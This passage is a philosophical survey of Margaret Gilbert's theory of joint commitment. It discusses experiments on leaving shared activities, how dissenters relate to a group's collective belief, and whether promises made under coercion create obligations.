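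In the baseline version, nothing has gone wrong. In the test version, Ned and Olive have each decided to go only halfway, without telling the other. In a third version, they never had a plan together, and Olive has come across Ned on the path. On Gilbert's account, the joint commitment is equally in force in the baseline and test versions, so the answers for these two should be similar and those for the third should be lower.

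On a five-point scale, the 92 participants rated the accuracy of Olive's statement at an average of 4.56 in the baseline version, 2.43 when both hikers had given up and 2.86 when they had never had a plan. On the same scale, their average answers to whether Ned and Olive had a commitment to walk to the top were 4.08, 2.43 and 2.89. In a second experiment with 91 people, Olive instead said "We will walk to the top of the hill", in case the word "intention" had confused anyone, and the results were similar. Participants judged hikers who had secretly given up much as they judged hikers who had never had a plan.

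These results count against the claim that Larry and Meg still intend to paint the room after a private change of mind. They provide less evidence about consent. Olive has given up too, so participants may have rated her statement lower because it was dishonest. In the passage from Gilbert that Michael and Butterfill quote, only Ned has changed his mind. And since each hiker would gladly release the other, even someone who thinks consent is necessary might regard the plan as effectively over. Nobody in the story leaves, gives notice or asks permission, so the experiments do not directly test any of the three claims about leaving.

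The participants also rated whether Ned and Olive had an obligation to walk to the top. Their answers did not differ between the versions, even though the pair had made a plan in one and had only met on the path in another. Michael and Butterfill speculate that "obligation" struck people as too strong a word for a casual hike. If so, the question could not have detected the weaker, non-moral kind of obligation that Gilbert has in mind. Michael and Butterfill conclude that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action, even when researchers collect them systematically.

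### Children whose partner leaves

*The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) describes two early experiments with young children that Maria Gräfenhain, Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello published in 2009. In the first, an adult abandoned a game with a child. Three-year-olds protested more if the adult had explicitly committed herself to playing than if she had just joined in, but two-year-olds did not. In the second, the researchers tempted the children to leave for something more attractive. Children who had made a commitment were less likely to go than those who had not, and if they did go, they were more likely to take leave of the adult, look back at her nervously or return after a short absence.

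The second experiment is good evidence about notice, because the children acted on the expectation themselves. It is harder to say whether any of them were asking permission, since a nervous look back might be a request, an apology or a check on whether the adult was cross. To find out, the researchers would have needed the adult to object, so they could see whether the child stayed.

*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) examines what children do while an activity is still going on. Of 36 three-year-olds, half agreed to do a puzzle together with a puppet, and half did their own puzzle beside it. At one point the child and the puppet had to fetch some blocks from across the room, and the puppet stopped halfway to pick up its cap. Children who had agreed to play together were more likely to wait. They were also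 more likely to help the puppet when it needed help and to take over its part when it was reluctant. There was no clear difference between the groups in reporting the puppet's cheating or sharing the reward equally. Waiting for the puppet resembles Jack's keeping to Sue's pace. It suggests that three-year-olds adjust to a partner during a joint activity, but nobody in the experiment tried to end one. The groups also differed in how they played as well as in what they had agreed, so the agreement alone may not explain the results.

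Michael and colleagues urge caution about how much children of this age understand. They cite an older experiment in which children aged five to ten heard about Peter, who fails to meet Fiona at the swimming pool. In one version the two had agreed to meet, and in the other they had not. Only the oldest children, who were nine and a half on average, thought Peter naughtier when he had broken an agreement. A three-year-old who protests when a game stops may simply want it to go on.

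In 2019, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello investigated how three- and five-year-olds think a joint commitment is dissolved. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the three-year-olds reacted differently to a partner who broke an explicit commitment depending on whether the partner gave an excuse. This supports the claim that children object to some ways of leaving more than others. It does not by itself show that they think a partner needs their agreement to leave, since a child might accept an excuse as sufficient without thinking she could have refused it.

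Bonalumi and colleagues came closer to testing consent by measuring whether children would release a partner. Sixty children aged three each played with a puppet partner at a box full of tubes. The child and the partner had to push each tube at the same time to get the stickers inside. The partner never asked the child to play or made any agreement. As they started the last tube, another puppet appeared at the door. For half the children, it invited the partner to play a different game next door, and for the rest, it needed help with a hurt finger. The partner told the child why it wanted to go and asked, "What shall I do?" After a pause, it asked whether it should stay or go. Each child went through this twice.

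The researchers counted "Go to Alex" or "Oh, OK" as release, and "Stay here" or "There's one more" as protest. Children protested in 52 per cent of trials and released the partner in 32 per cent. They were no more willing to release a partner leaving to help someone than one leaving to have fun. Among children whose partner was leaving to help, those who had been better at justifying their own choices in an earlier task were less likely to release the partner. Bonalumi and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and speculate that children who argue well are used to getting their way.

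Three-year-olds may still take a partner's reasons into account, even though the experiment found no difference between the two motives. The sample was small, and a room full of colourful balls may have seemed to them a good reason to leave. In another study that Bonalumi and colleagues discuss, children of the same age judged a broken promise less harshly when the partner had broken it to help someone. Still, the finding of no difference doesn't support the idea that children this young feel bound to waive their claim when a partner has a moral duty elsewhere, as Andersen and Andersen's lasagne case would require of an adult.

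The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of consent. The puppet asked the child what it should do, which suggested that the decision was partly the child's. Many of the protests, such as "Help me!", express a wish for the puppet to stay without implying that it is not allowed to leave. The puppet left whatever the child said, so the experiment included many departures after a refusal. A test of Gilbert's rule needs such cases, but the researchers scored nothing after the child's answer. If children who had said "Stay here" had treated the puppet's departure as worse than children who were never asked did, that would have been some evidence that they thought their consent mattered.

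### How apes stop playing

Other animals cannot answer questions about permission, but observers can record how they leave a shared activity. In *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive bonobos and chimpanzees. They distinguished joint commitment as a product, the feeling of obligation, from joint commitment as a process, the signals partners use to enter and leave an activity, and looked only for the process.

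Bonobos exchanged looks or signals before 90 per cent of their interactions and chimpanzees before 69 per cent. Bonobos looked at their partner or made a signal at the end of 92 per cent of interactions, and chimpanzees at the end of 86 per cent. These exit phases lasted about 17 seconds on average in bonobos and 14 in chimpanzees. Bonobos had fewer and shorter exit phases with socially close partners, while closeness made no difference in chimpanzees. Heesen and colleagues compare the bonobos to people, who are less formal with their friends.

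Apes, then, seldom just stop and walk away. But the count of exit phases includes cases in which only one partner looked at the other, so it does not show that both partners agreed to stop. A look before leaving also does not show that the partner expected one. To test that, observers would have to compare how apes respond when a partner leaves with and without a signal. The study is evidence that apes often do something that could serve as notice, but it cannot show that they judge a silent departure wrong or that they need the partner's consent to leave.

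Heesen and colleagues also describe how people end a conversation, which complicates the surveys about walking. In English, each speaker typically says "okay" to show readiness to stop, and someone who wants to leave tends to cite an outside necessity, as in "I really have to go". The other person usually agrees. Such an exchange can be read as notice or as a request that is almost never refused, and only a reply such as "No, please stay" would show which it was. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar concede that Gilbert does not require an explicit request, and that this may blur the line between informing a partner and asking her. Some participants who rated notice at 5 may have been imagining an exchange in which the partner says "Of course", which Gilbert would count as concurrence.

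### Feeling committed and being committed

Michael and colleagues ask what makes people feel and act committed, rather than when they really are obligated. In their account, a sense of commitment can arise whenever one person has a goal and another person's contribution is crucial to it. The first feels that the second is committed to the extent that she expects the contribution because her goal depends on it. The second feels committed to the extent that he is motivated by his belief that she expects it. Neither has to promise anything or express readiness.

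This sense of commitment comes in degrees. Michael and colleagues adapt Gilbert's example of two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who have fallen into the habit of smoking together during their break. If Polly doesn't appear one day, she will probably feel that she owes Pam more of an explanation after three years of this than after three weeks. The feeling may be stronger if Pam relies on Polly's lighter or climbs five flights of stairs to meet her. Philosophers have usually treated a commitment as either in place or not, but if it can also be weak or strong, a survey rating of 3 out of 6 is ambiguous. It might mean that people are unsure whether a duty exists, or that they sense a weak obligation.

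People can also feel committed when hardly anyone would say they are. In another example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, and his dog bounds over expecting a game. Sam had not intended to play but may now feel obliged to, even though he does not need the dog's consent to go on tidying. Conversely, someone who has forgotten a promise feels no commitment but is still bound by it.

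A survey can show that people believe leavers owe notice without showing that leavers owe it. In *Quasi-Psychologism about Collective Intention*, Rachar (2021) notes that the judgements of participants in his own experiments do not create these obligations. Whether a practice is justified is a further question that calls for moral argument. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, likewise distinguishes theories of what people ought to do from theories of how they make moral judgements.

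The experiments matter more to Gilbert than to most philosophers, because she argues from how people ordinarily think and talk about acting together. As Michael and Butterfill point out, she also holds that people who share an intention understand that they have the obligations she describes. If most people do not think that a partner needs the others' consent to leave, she loses part of her evidence for that rule, although the rule might still be true.

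Common beliefs can also affect what people owe each other, because Gilbert's theory allows for background understandings. The surveys suggest that many Americans assume either person may leave a casual walk after saying goodbye. But the surveys don't show what two people would owe each other without a shared assumption about leaving, which is when Gilbert's default rule is supposed to apply.

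## A member who rejects the group's stated view

People who disagree with a group often don't want to leave it. A judge on a prize jury may find the winning novel dull and still hope to serve next year. Her dissent is riskier than Nora's complaints about the green paint, because when a group is committed to a view, voicing an objection may itself breach the commitment.

In Gilbert's account, people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body, and so to speak and act like a single believer. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, rejected the more obvious account, that a group believes something when most of its members do. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, give an example to show why. Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen says "Yes, indeed!" to be agreeable. They then meet Fred,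 who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Gilbert and Pilchman find her statement correct whatever she and Joe privately think.

### Roz and Mark

In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), Gilbert imagines Roz, a pacifist who thinks that one country is never justified in taking up arms against another. Mark forcefully declares that a defensive war is justifiable. Roz would rather not argue, so she says "Yes, indeed". According to Gilbert, either of them could now properly say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable", even if Mark too privately thought the opposite.

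Neither Mark nor Roz has to believe the proposition, because they create the collective belief by expressing readiness to let it stand as their view. Mark does this by asserting it, and Roz by assenting. Gilbert and Pilchman mention several motives people may have for going along, such as wanting to end the discussion or hoping to curry favour with someone powerful, but Roz's motive doesn't change what she owes afterwards.

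In *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, Townsend (2015) describes what Roz and Mark owe each other when they believe, as a body, that a defensive war is justifiable. Each must speak and act in ways that fit this collective belief. They must affirm it when the occasion calls for it and may not flatly contradict it, but neither has to pretend to hold it personally. If a friend asks what the two of them have concluded about war and Roz answers that it is always wrong, Mark has the standing to rebuke her, perhaps by saying "But you just agreed with me!"

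Mark may have a simpler complaint, though, which is that Roz misled him because he took "Yes, indeed" as her own opinion. To rule this out, we need a case where nobody was misled. Suppose five judges award a prize, and all of them know that one voted against the winner. At the ceremony she tells a reporter, "It isn't the best novel." She hasn't misled her colleagues, but they would probably still feel entitled to complain. This case is therefore better evidence for Gilbert's account than Roz and Mark's, although the judges may also have agreed on rules about talking to the press.

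It is also unclear how long Roz stays bound. Gilbert's default has no time limit, so Mark could in principle hold her to her "Yes, indeed" next month. Most people would find this absurd. Gilbert could explain their reaction by a background understanding that any commitment made by agreeing over dinner ends with the conversation. If that understanding is as common as it seems, casual agreement creates much weaker commitments than Gilbert's example suggests.

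### What "personally" allows

Roz can disagree with the view without breaching the commitment if she begins with a preface such as "I personally do not believe that", which tells her listeners that she is speaking for herself. Her obligation concerns what she says as one of the pair. Gilbert and Pilchman allow that she may not need the preface when she is clearly not speaking as a party to the commitment. At a meeting of her pacifist society, nobody would take her to be speaking for both herself and Mark.

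This exception lets Roz explain at length to Mark, as well as to other people, what is wrong with defensive wars, once she has given the preface. But she still may not deny that she and Mark, as a pair, believe such wars are justifiable. If she tells the friend "Personally, I don't believe it", he may well take her dissent as confirmation that the pair does. Keeping quiet is not always enough either. When someone asks what the pair thinks, she owes it to Mark to answer truthfully, and a pacifist may find it harder to say "We think a defensive war is justifiable" than to refrain from saying the opposite.

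The preface also works only for speech. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that some collective beliefs constrain what members do. If a couple collectively believe that smoking is bad, each of them is constrained in smoking as well as in talking about it. A collective belief that everyone should do what they can to conserve energy bears on which car to buy, but a collective belief in the big bang hardly affects anyone's daily life. A husband who lights a cigarette does not conform to the couple's view by adding that he personally sees no harm in it. Members can therefore dissent fairly freely about cosmology, but much less freely about how to live.

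A dissenter who oversteps these limits risks a rebuke. Line Edslev Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, notes that on Gilbert's account the others may even ostracise her. Ostracism can be much worse than a rebuke, especially if she depends on the group for work or company. Her colleagues have no standing to rebuke her if she prefaces her doubt with "Personally", but they can still stop inviting her.

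Dissenters may also become rarer over time. Gilbert and Pilchman expect that members who had no opinion beforehand will tend to adopt the group's view as their own, since they are committed to expressing it. If so, a view that nobody held at first could gain sincere supporters who have seen no evidence for it.

### Talking a group out of its view

If Roz wants the pair to stop believing that a defensive war is justifiable, and not just permission to disagree, she needs Mark's help. A brief exchange may be enough, such as Mark saying "Actually, I'm not so sure" and Roz replying "Nor am I".

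Townsend quotes a fuller example from Gilbert, about an alliance of three states represented by Peter, Antoine and Karl. The alliance believes that bombing a certain country is the way to achieve a certain goal. Each state now has its own reasons for wanting the bombing to stop. Karl speaks first, in the name of his own country, and asks whether the bombing will really achieve the goal. Peter says that this isn't clear and that, given the people they are up against, bombing is just as likely to have the opposite effect. Karl and Antoine eagerly approve, and the alliance has a new collective belief.

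Karl begins with a question, and Peter introduces his doubts with "I'd say", so neither has to contradict the alliance flatly before finding out whether the others are ready to change their minds. They also need an argument about whether the bombing works. Karl's government may want to stop the bombing because an election is near, but that would not show that it is ineffective. Gilbert treats the delegates' private motives as causes of the change, while the alliance's reason for changing its belief is the character of the people it is fighting.

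All three states want the same thing here, so nobody uses a veto. Suppose instead that Antoine says, "I still think it will work." Under Gilbert's default rule, the others need his concurrence, so the alliance still believes the bombing will work even though two of its three members do not. Karl and Peter may not announce in the alliance's name that it is futile, but each may say so for his own country. They could also say so as a pair, as long as they make clear that they are not speaking for the alliance, since nothing in Gilbert's theory prevents two members from forming a collective belief of their own.

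Antoine's refusal does not by itself oblige the others to keep bombing. The alliance believes that bombing is the way to reach its goal, but it can believe this without planning to bomb. Whether Karl's country must keep sending aircraft depends on what else the three states have committed to do.

A group can avoid Antoine's veto by agreeing beforehand on another procedure, as Rex's group did for its goals. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a group whose members are jointly committed to believe, in a particular context, whatever their leader expresses belief in. A dissenter in this group has to persuade only the leader, but if she fails, persuading every other member won't change the group's view.

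### Belief or acceptance

Some philosophers doubt that Roz and Mark share a belief at all. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that groups adopt such views as a means to their goals, so the views are a kind of acceptance rather than belief. Townsend lists Meijers (1999) among the critics who hold this position. A person who accepts something uses it as a premise for some purpose. A trial lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she writes her closing speech, even if she believes he is guilty. She can choose to accept this because it is useful, whereas belief aims at truth and people cannot believe things at will.

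As Gilbert and Pilchman point out, neither side in this debate denies that what Gilbert describes happens, so Roz could owe Mark something on either view. But her obligation may leave her somewhat more room to dissent if the critics are right that groups accept views rather than believe them. If she and Mark have accepted a proposition only to keep the peace at dinner, she is plausibly free to contradict it tomorrow. Similarly, if the alliance has only accepted that bombing works, Karl can argue that the assumption is no longer useful without having to show that it is false.

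Gilbert replies that the critics should look at the group rather than its members. Roz decided to agree to avoid an argument, but it does not follow that the pair decided anything or had her reason. Gilbert and Pilchman add an example in which one of six strangers in a train compartment says that it is far too stuffy, and the rest murmur their assent. Acceptance requires a decision by whoever accepts, but these six were not a group until they agreed, so there was no group to make the decision. The example also shows how easily people acquire obligations in Gilbert's theory, since a passenger who has murmured "Agreed!" now owes it to the other five not to say, without some qualification, that the air is fine.

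Townsend thinks the critics have a point and tries to revise the theory to meet it. He imagines a tobacco company that commits itself to believing that smoking does not cause cancer, because the belief would be good for business. Its members have considered whether the belief would be useful, but not whether it is true, so it seems strange to say that the company believes it. Townsend proposes that people collectively believe something only if they are jointly committed to it as true, which requires them to have settled for themselves whether it is true. The delegates meet this condition because they discussed whether the bombing would work, but Roz and Mark probably do not.

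In Gilbert's version, a member speaking for the group must keep to the group's stated view. Townsend's revision would also require her to be prepared to defend that view with reasons that bear on its truth, which is difficult to do honestly if she rejects it. The other members would have the same obligation, so they would owe her an answer when she presents contrary evidence. Antoine, for example, could hardly respond to Karl's question by simply refusing to discuss the matter.

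Townsend leaves open whether a group can settle a question differently from how its members have settled it individually, and a dissenter's position depends on the answer. If members must all be personally convinced, then nobody who rejects a view can be a party to it, and Roz has no duties of this kind. If they need not be, Townsend has to explain how someone can help to settle a question in favour of an answer she thinks is false.

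The philosopher Kay Mathiesen objects that group views of the kind Gilbert describes are unlikely to be epistemically rational, which roughly means responding properly to evidence. New evidence often reaches one member first, and in Gilbert's theory that member is obligated not to contradict the group's view. Gilbert can answer that the alliance changed its belief for a good reason. But the delegates all wanted the change before anyone mentioned a reason, so the example does not show how well a group would respond if one member had the evidence and the rest were content with the existing view.

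### Scientists who find contrary evidence

Scientists are often in that position, and Gilbert thinks that collective beliefs slow them down. Andersen reports Gilbert's argument, published in 2000, that scientists who are jointly committed to a view are obliged not to call it into question. The commitment may also affect their thinking, even "inhibiting one from pursuing spontaneous doubt about the group view". Outsiders are party to few or none of a field's commitments, which Gilbert believes helps them bring about change.

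Gilbert argues mainly from ordinary life that scientists have collective beliefs. If two people can form a collective belief by agreeing about the weather, scientists who constantly discuss their work should form a great many. Andersen accepts this for research teams and other small groups but doubts that it holds for whole scientific communities. A community's belief has to matter to its members generally, and they need a motive to commit to it. Normally, experts test a claim until they broadly agree, and most of their colleagues then believe it because the experts do. It is hard to see what anyone would then gain from a joint commitment.

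Kristina Rolin, a philosopher of science, has suggested that joint commitment can help scientists who rely on assumptions they could not defend themselves. If the whole community is jointly committed to those assumptions, the relevant experts are obligated to defend them on the scientists' behalf. Andersen is not persuaded that a whole community would take on such obligations for a mere assumption, and she asks how its members would choose which assumptions to include.

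She thinks the best candidate for a community's collective belief is the outcome of a consensus conference. In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health held one on diagnosing and treating ulcers. The philosopher Paul Thagard attended it as part of his research on the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Doctors needed an agreed view because the theory directly affected how they should treat patients. A panel of 14, chosen for their expertise and neutrality, heard presentations by 22 researchers with different views. Audience members spoke in open discussions, and the panel then deliberated in private and issued a statement.

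Andersen thinks some panellists probably disagreed with parts of the statement but let it stand as the panel's view. Such a panellist is like Roz, except that the panellist had a proper chance to argue first. She may tell a journalist that she personally has doubts about a recommendation, but she may not say, as a member of the panel, that it is wrong. To change the statement, she needs the other thirteen panellists to agree, which would be hard to arrange once they have all gone home.

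It is less clear that the statement binds anyone outside the panel. Andersen finds it plausible that members of the research community expressed willingness to let the view stand, most of them tacitly. She points to the panel's neutrality, the diversity of the speakers, and the members' opportunity to be heard. But having an opportunity to object is not the same as agreeing. Gilbert's theory requires everyone involved to express readiness, and a researcher who stayed at home and thought the bacterial theory mistaken has done nothing like Roz's "Yes, indeed". He may well have good reason to take the panel's advice seriously, but it is doubtful that he owes it to his colleagues not to contradict it.

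The panel also described its statement as a "snapshot in time" of the state of knowledge. Andersen argues that this limits the statement's power to make scientists ignore contrary evidence. In Gilbert's terms, one could treat the phrase as a background understanding that the panel's view holds only until someone learns more. A panellist who later found strong evidence against that view could then say so without first needing the other thirteen panellists to release her.

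Some organisations provide for revision more formally. The European Mathematical Society introduced a code of practice for responsible research in 2012. Its ethics committee drafted the code, and a council of about 100 delegates approved it. Andersen understands that the society will consider revising the code every three years in light of members' comments. A member who dislikes a clause can therefore expect the society to consider her objection, though she may have to wait until the next review.

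Andersen has two further reasons for doubting that collective beliefs hold scientists back. One, from her work with Hanne Andersen, is that a member who breaches a commitment may escape rebuke if circumstances have changed, as they did with the storm in the lasagne example. New evidence could be such a change. But colleagues attached to a theory will often deny that the evidence is good, so the scientist may be rebuked in exactly the cases where she most needs the excuse.

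Her other reason is that scientists also have norms about research, such as sharing counterevidence with colleagues. If joint commitments are as common as Gilbert claims, these norms are collective beliefs too. A scientist who finds evidence against an established theory must then violate one commitment or the other, and Gilbert has not shown that the commitment to the theory is harder to violate. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that joint commitment simply silences scientists, but a scientist whose obligations conflict may still hesitate longer than one who is only obligated to share what she has found.

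The conflict may not arise often, however, if Gilbert is right about the preface. Scientists normally publish under their own names, and readers take a paper to state what its authors think. A researcher can therefore report evidence against the accepted view of ulcers, and say that she doubts that view, without claiming to speak for her field. In doing so, she follows the norm of sharing counterevidence without breaching the joint commitment.

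If collective beliefs do slow science, they probably do so mainly by discouraging scientists from pursuing their doubts. Andersen explains why this would be difficult to detect. Scientists rely on well-established claims in their research and teach them to students, so they will dislike evidence against such a claim whether or not they are jointly committed to it. Differences in training may also explain why outsiders sometimes succeed where they fail, since people educated differently learn to look at a problem differently. To isolate the effect of joint commitment, a researcher would need to compare scientists who had the same training and relied equally on a claim, but only some of whom had agreed to let it stand as their group's view.

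## Promises made at gunpoint and pacts to do wrong

Roz said she agreed with Mark to avoid an argument. Jack has a much better excuse for his promise to Carol. He catches her robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. In his review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), David Lefkowitz reports Gilbert's view that Jack now has an obligation to Carol, although morality does not require him to keep his promise.

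Gilbert treats a promise as a kind of joint commitment, so Jack cannot cancel his promise to the burglar without the burglar's agreement. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, compares a joint commitment to a lock that opens only if every party turns a key.

### Can a threat produce a real promise?

Many philosophers would say that Jack has only appeared to make a promise. Gilbert answers two arguments for this view. She writes about agreements, but believes coercion affects promises in essentially the same way.

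One argument is that agreements are voluntary by definition, and a person with a gun to her head does not act voluntarily. Gilbert replies that "voluntary" is ambiguous. Suppose a trickster covers up a contract to buy a house, and Betty signs it thinking she is giving him her autograph. She never decided to sign a contract, so she has not agreed to buy anything. If he holds a gun to her head instead, she may well decide to sign, because the alternative is worse. In Gilbert's view, an agreement has to be voluntary only in the sense that each party decides in favour of it, and Betty does this if she decides to sign at gunpoint.

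The other argument is that a genuine agreement always creates a moral obligation to keep it, and a coerced agreement creates none, so a coerced agreement is not genuine. Gilbert objects that people generally know when they have agreed to something. If the argument were sound, they would first have to judge whether the pressure on them was morally equivalent to coercion, which can be a delicate question.

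Eric Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, accepts Gilbert's argument that people can be forced to promise, but denies that such promises have any moral force. He and Gilbert therefore agree that Jack made a promise but disagree about its effect.

### Three claims about Jack's obligation

Gilbert's position combines three claims, and a critic can accept some of them without the others:

1. The obligation exists. It comes from the structure of the joint commitment, so it does not depend on how the parties came to make the commitment or on what they committed themselves to do.
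2. It is not a moral requirement.
3. Morality may forbid one party to keep the commitment, and may forbid the other to demand that she keep it.

Gilbert compares two emergencies to argue that an obligation can exist even when nobody should act on it. Sally is out walking when a child falls and breaks its arm. A minute later an elderly person collapses nearby with a heart attack. Sally should go to the elderly person, and Gilbert thinks her obligation to give the child immediate help has disappeared, since we would not say she violated it. But someone who agreed to attend a party and misses it to save a life does break an agreement, even though she is right to do so. Gilbert infers that the obligation to keep an agreement lasts as long as the agreement does, whatever else happens.

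This comparison supports her view of Jack less well. The agreement to attend the party was sound, and something more important came up later, whereas Jack's promise was defective from the start. Gilbert has to rely on her account of how joint commitments form to show that the defect makes no difference. Jack openly expressed his readiness, and both he and Carol knew what had happened. But she gives no reason to change their mind to a critic who thinks that the absence of threats is a further condition.

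In 1993 Gilbert tried to stay neutral on whether to call such obligations moral, though she was inclined not to. She pointed out that a fact can matter morally without being a moral fact. If a certain cheese will blind your guests, you must not serve it, but that fact about the cheese is medical. Similarly, Jack's promise may be something he should consider in deciding what to do, even if it places him under no moral requirement.

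According to Gilbert, Carol would not be morally justified in demanding Jack's silence, and he is free to call the police. In other cases, morality forbids keeping the commitment. If an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he rampages through her house, she may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room. If Alice promises Belle that she will kill Cass, Gilbert holds that Alice has an obligation to Belle but ought not to fulfil it. In her 2022 account, Gilbert says that partners in wrongdoing keep the standing to make demands on each other, but that to act acceptably they must neither make those demands nor give in to them.

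The moral philosopher R. M. Hare worried that people might comply uncritically with obligations they thought of as non-moral. Gilbert answers that such an obligation does not settle what one should do. But she also explains that forcing someone into an agreement can be worthwhile because the victim may feel bound and act on that feeling, without realising that she is free to weigh the obligation against other things. So on Gilbert's own account, extorted agreements can work because their victims make the mistake Hare feared.

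### The lazy plunderer

Bratman draws a different conclusion from a case in which two willing partners, a pillager and a lazy plunderer, raid a village together and the plunderer slacks off in his search for loot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bratman thinks the wrongfulness of the raid undermines the pillager's entitlement to hold his partner to account. Nobody can be obligated to do his part in such a raid, so people can share an intention without being obligated to each other. This fits Bratman's view that partners owe each other whatever moral principles, such as Principle F, require of them.

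Gilbert replies that the case shows only that the obligation is "of a different kind". She and her opponent can both say that the plunderer ought to stop searching altogether, so his laziness is little help in deciding between their views.

Suppose, though, that halfway through the village the plunderer becomes ashamed and wants to go home. In Bratman's view, the pillager has no claim on him to stay. In Gilbert's view, morality requires the plunderer to stop at once, but he still breaks a commitment by leaving, because the pillager has not agreed to let him go. The survey about the cash-machine burglars does not show which view is right, because its question about leaving was only about giving notice.

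Gilbert also mentions that someone might do his part in a wrongful project to avoid his partners' rebukes or because he does not want to let them down. Bratman can accept this as a claim about what motivates people. A plunderer who dreads being called a coward has a motive to keep searching whether or not the pillager is entitled to complain.

### A rebuke that makes sense

Lefkowitz agrees with Gilbert that Carol can cite Jack's promise to rebuke him for calling the police. He illustrates the point by imagining a second burglar, Fran, who also robbed Jack but never asked him to promise anything. It would be bizarre for Fran to rebuke Jack, but not bizarre in the same way for Carol to do so.

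But Lefkowitz thinks this shows only that the promise makes Carol's rebuke intelligible. He relies on Gilbert's own distinction between genuine and imputed obligations. A genuine obligation gives a person sufficient reason to act, so rationality requires her to do it if all else is equal. An imputed obligation is one that people say gives such a reason, whether or not it does. Legal obligations are an example. If a forgotten bylaw obliges shopkeepers to sweep the pavement before eight, an inspector can intelligibly cite it, but a shopkeeper with a clean pavement may have no reason to sweep. Lefkowitz thinks that every joint commitment creates an imputed obligation, but that the obligation is genuine only if something more is true of the commitment.

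The comparison with Fran fits both views equally well, but the views differ if Jack calls the police only because it suits him. By Gilbert's definition, a genuine obligation also defeats inclination and self-interest, so Jack would be acting contrary to reason, but Lefkowitz does not think that he would.

Gilbert could answer that Jack usually has better reasons, such as protecting the next household. To set those reasons aside, suppose that Carol has given up burglary for good and Jack only wants his watch back. It is hard to believe that he ought to let the watch go because he promised. Gilbert might say that his ownership of the watch is a moral consideration, not just a matter of self-interest. In 1993 she allowed that a coerced person is morally entitled to break the agreement, and that the person's own pain and anguish could be reason enough. This answer lets her conclude that Jack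 may break his promise, but robbery victims nearly always have some such entitlement, so their promises would hardly ever affect what they should do.

Gilbert also defends Alice's obligation by arguing that when Belle paid for the promise, she was paying for Alice's future action. On this view Belle now owns that action, which explains why she can demand compensation if Alice does not perform it. Lefkowitz objects, surely rightly, that people can claim compensation only for what rightfully belongs to them, and that Belle has no right to Cass's death. Belle has a better case for getting her fee back, but that could be because Alice has no right to keep money for something she has not done, even if she never had an obligation to kill anyone.

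The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about whether an obligation that Gilbert explains through ownership can be as independent of morality as she wants. Her more recent explanation is that each party has standing as a co-author of the commitment. This avoids the problem, since Belle can help decide that Cass is to die without owning his death. But it would support only a demand that Alice act, not a claim for damages.

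### A reason that always loses

Lefkowitz also objects that even if such promises create genuine obligations, moral reasons would always override those obligations. He finds it odd to call something a genuine reason if it is always overridden. He suggests that a joint commitment creates a genuine obligation only if it is uncoerced and consistent with morality.

He seems right about "always" in Alice's case, because her promise could never be an acceptable reason to kill Cass. But Gilbert's 1993 paper contains a possible counterexample involving a coerced promise. Emily's father points a shotgun at Ben, who agrees to marry her. After an enjoyable evening with Emily, Ben decides that he would like to marry her anyway. Gilbert adds that if Ben is indecisive, his obligation may finally move him to do it.

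Morality does not override Ben's promise here, but he also has enough reason to marry Emily without it. The promise may lead him to marry her without giving him any further reason to do so. The case would be a harder test of Gilbert's theory if Ben found the reasons for and against marriage exactly balanced. The theory implies that the promise should then decide the matter, so Ben ought to marry Emily because of a promise he made when her father threatened to shoot him, which seems a bad way to decide whether to marry.

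Chwang would say that the promise adds nothing. He argues that we value promising because it lets people take on obligations voluntarily and on their own, whereas someone who extorts a promise imposes an obligation from outside. He therefore rejects the idea that a coerced promise has some moral force that the wrongness of the coercion outweighs. In his example, Johnny tramples another child's sandcastle and ought to apologise. His mother makes him promise at gunpoint to do so, just before she leaves the country for ever. If Johnny never apologises, Chwang thinks he commits one wrong by failing to apologise and no second wrong by breaking his promise.

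Gilbert could accept this count, since she need not regard the broken promise as a moral wrong. Chwang contradicts her more directly in discussing a mugger who makes his victim promise to post him money. He says that once the threat has gone, the victim has no good reason of any kind to send it. But his arguments are mainly about moral reasons, so they do little to challenge Gilbert's claim that the victim has a non-moral one. Lefkowitz's objection about self-interest is more damaging to that claim.

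Victims might sometimes benefit from being able to bind themselves. A burglar who knows that Jack's promise is worthless may prefer to shoot him. Chwang considers this kind of objection about enforcing coerced promises, and replies that the burglar may also just give up. He adds that enforcing these promises when the stakes were high enough would give criminals an incentive to raise the stakes.

In a group, the person who benefits from a coerced promise may be innocent. Chwang imagines that Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, and Charlie knows nothing about the threat. Chwang thinks the promise has no moral force, but Charlie's blameless reliance on Bill gives Bill a moral reason to help. If so, Bill might only need to warn Charlie in time for him to find someone else. In Gilbert's theory, Bill has an obligation to Charlie, and Charlie has done nothing that would make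 it wrong for him to insist on it. Bill would need Charlie's agreement to back out, even if he had warned him in time.

### Sharing an intention without cooperating

Jules Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, argues that coercion can leave a shared intention intact but rules out cooperation. Suppose Azealia and Bryn play for the same football team. They can score if they divide the effort equally, or if one does more and takes most of the praise, but not if each tries to outshine the other. Before the match, Bryn threatens Azealia until she accepts the lesser role. Both can then intend to score by having Bryn outshine Azealia, and they can coordinate well, but they are not cooperating.

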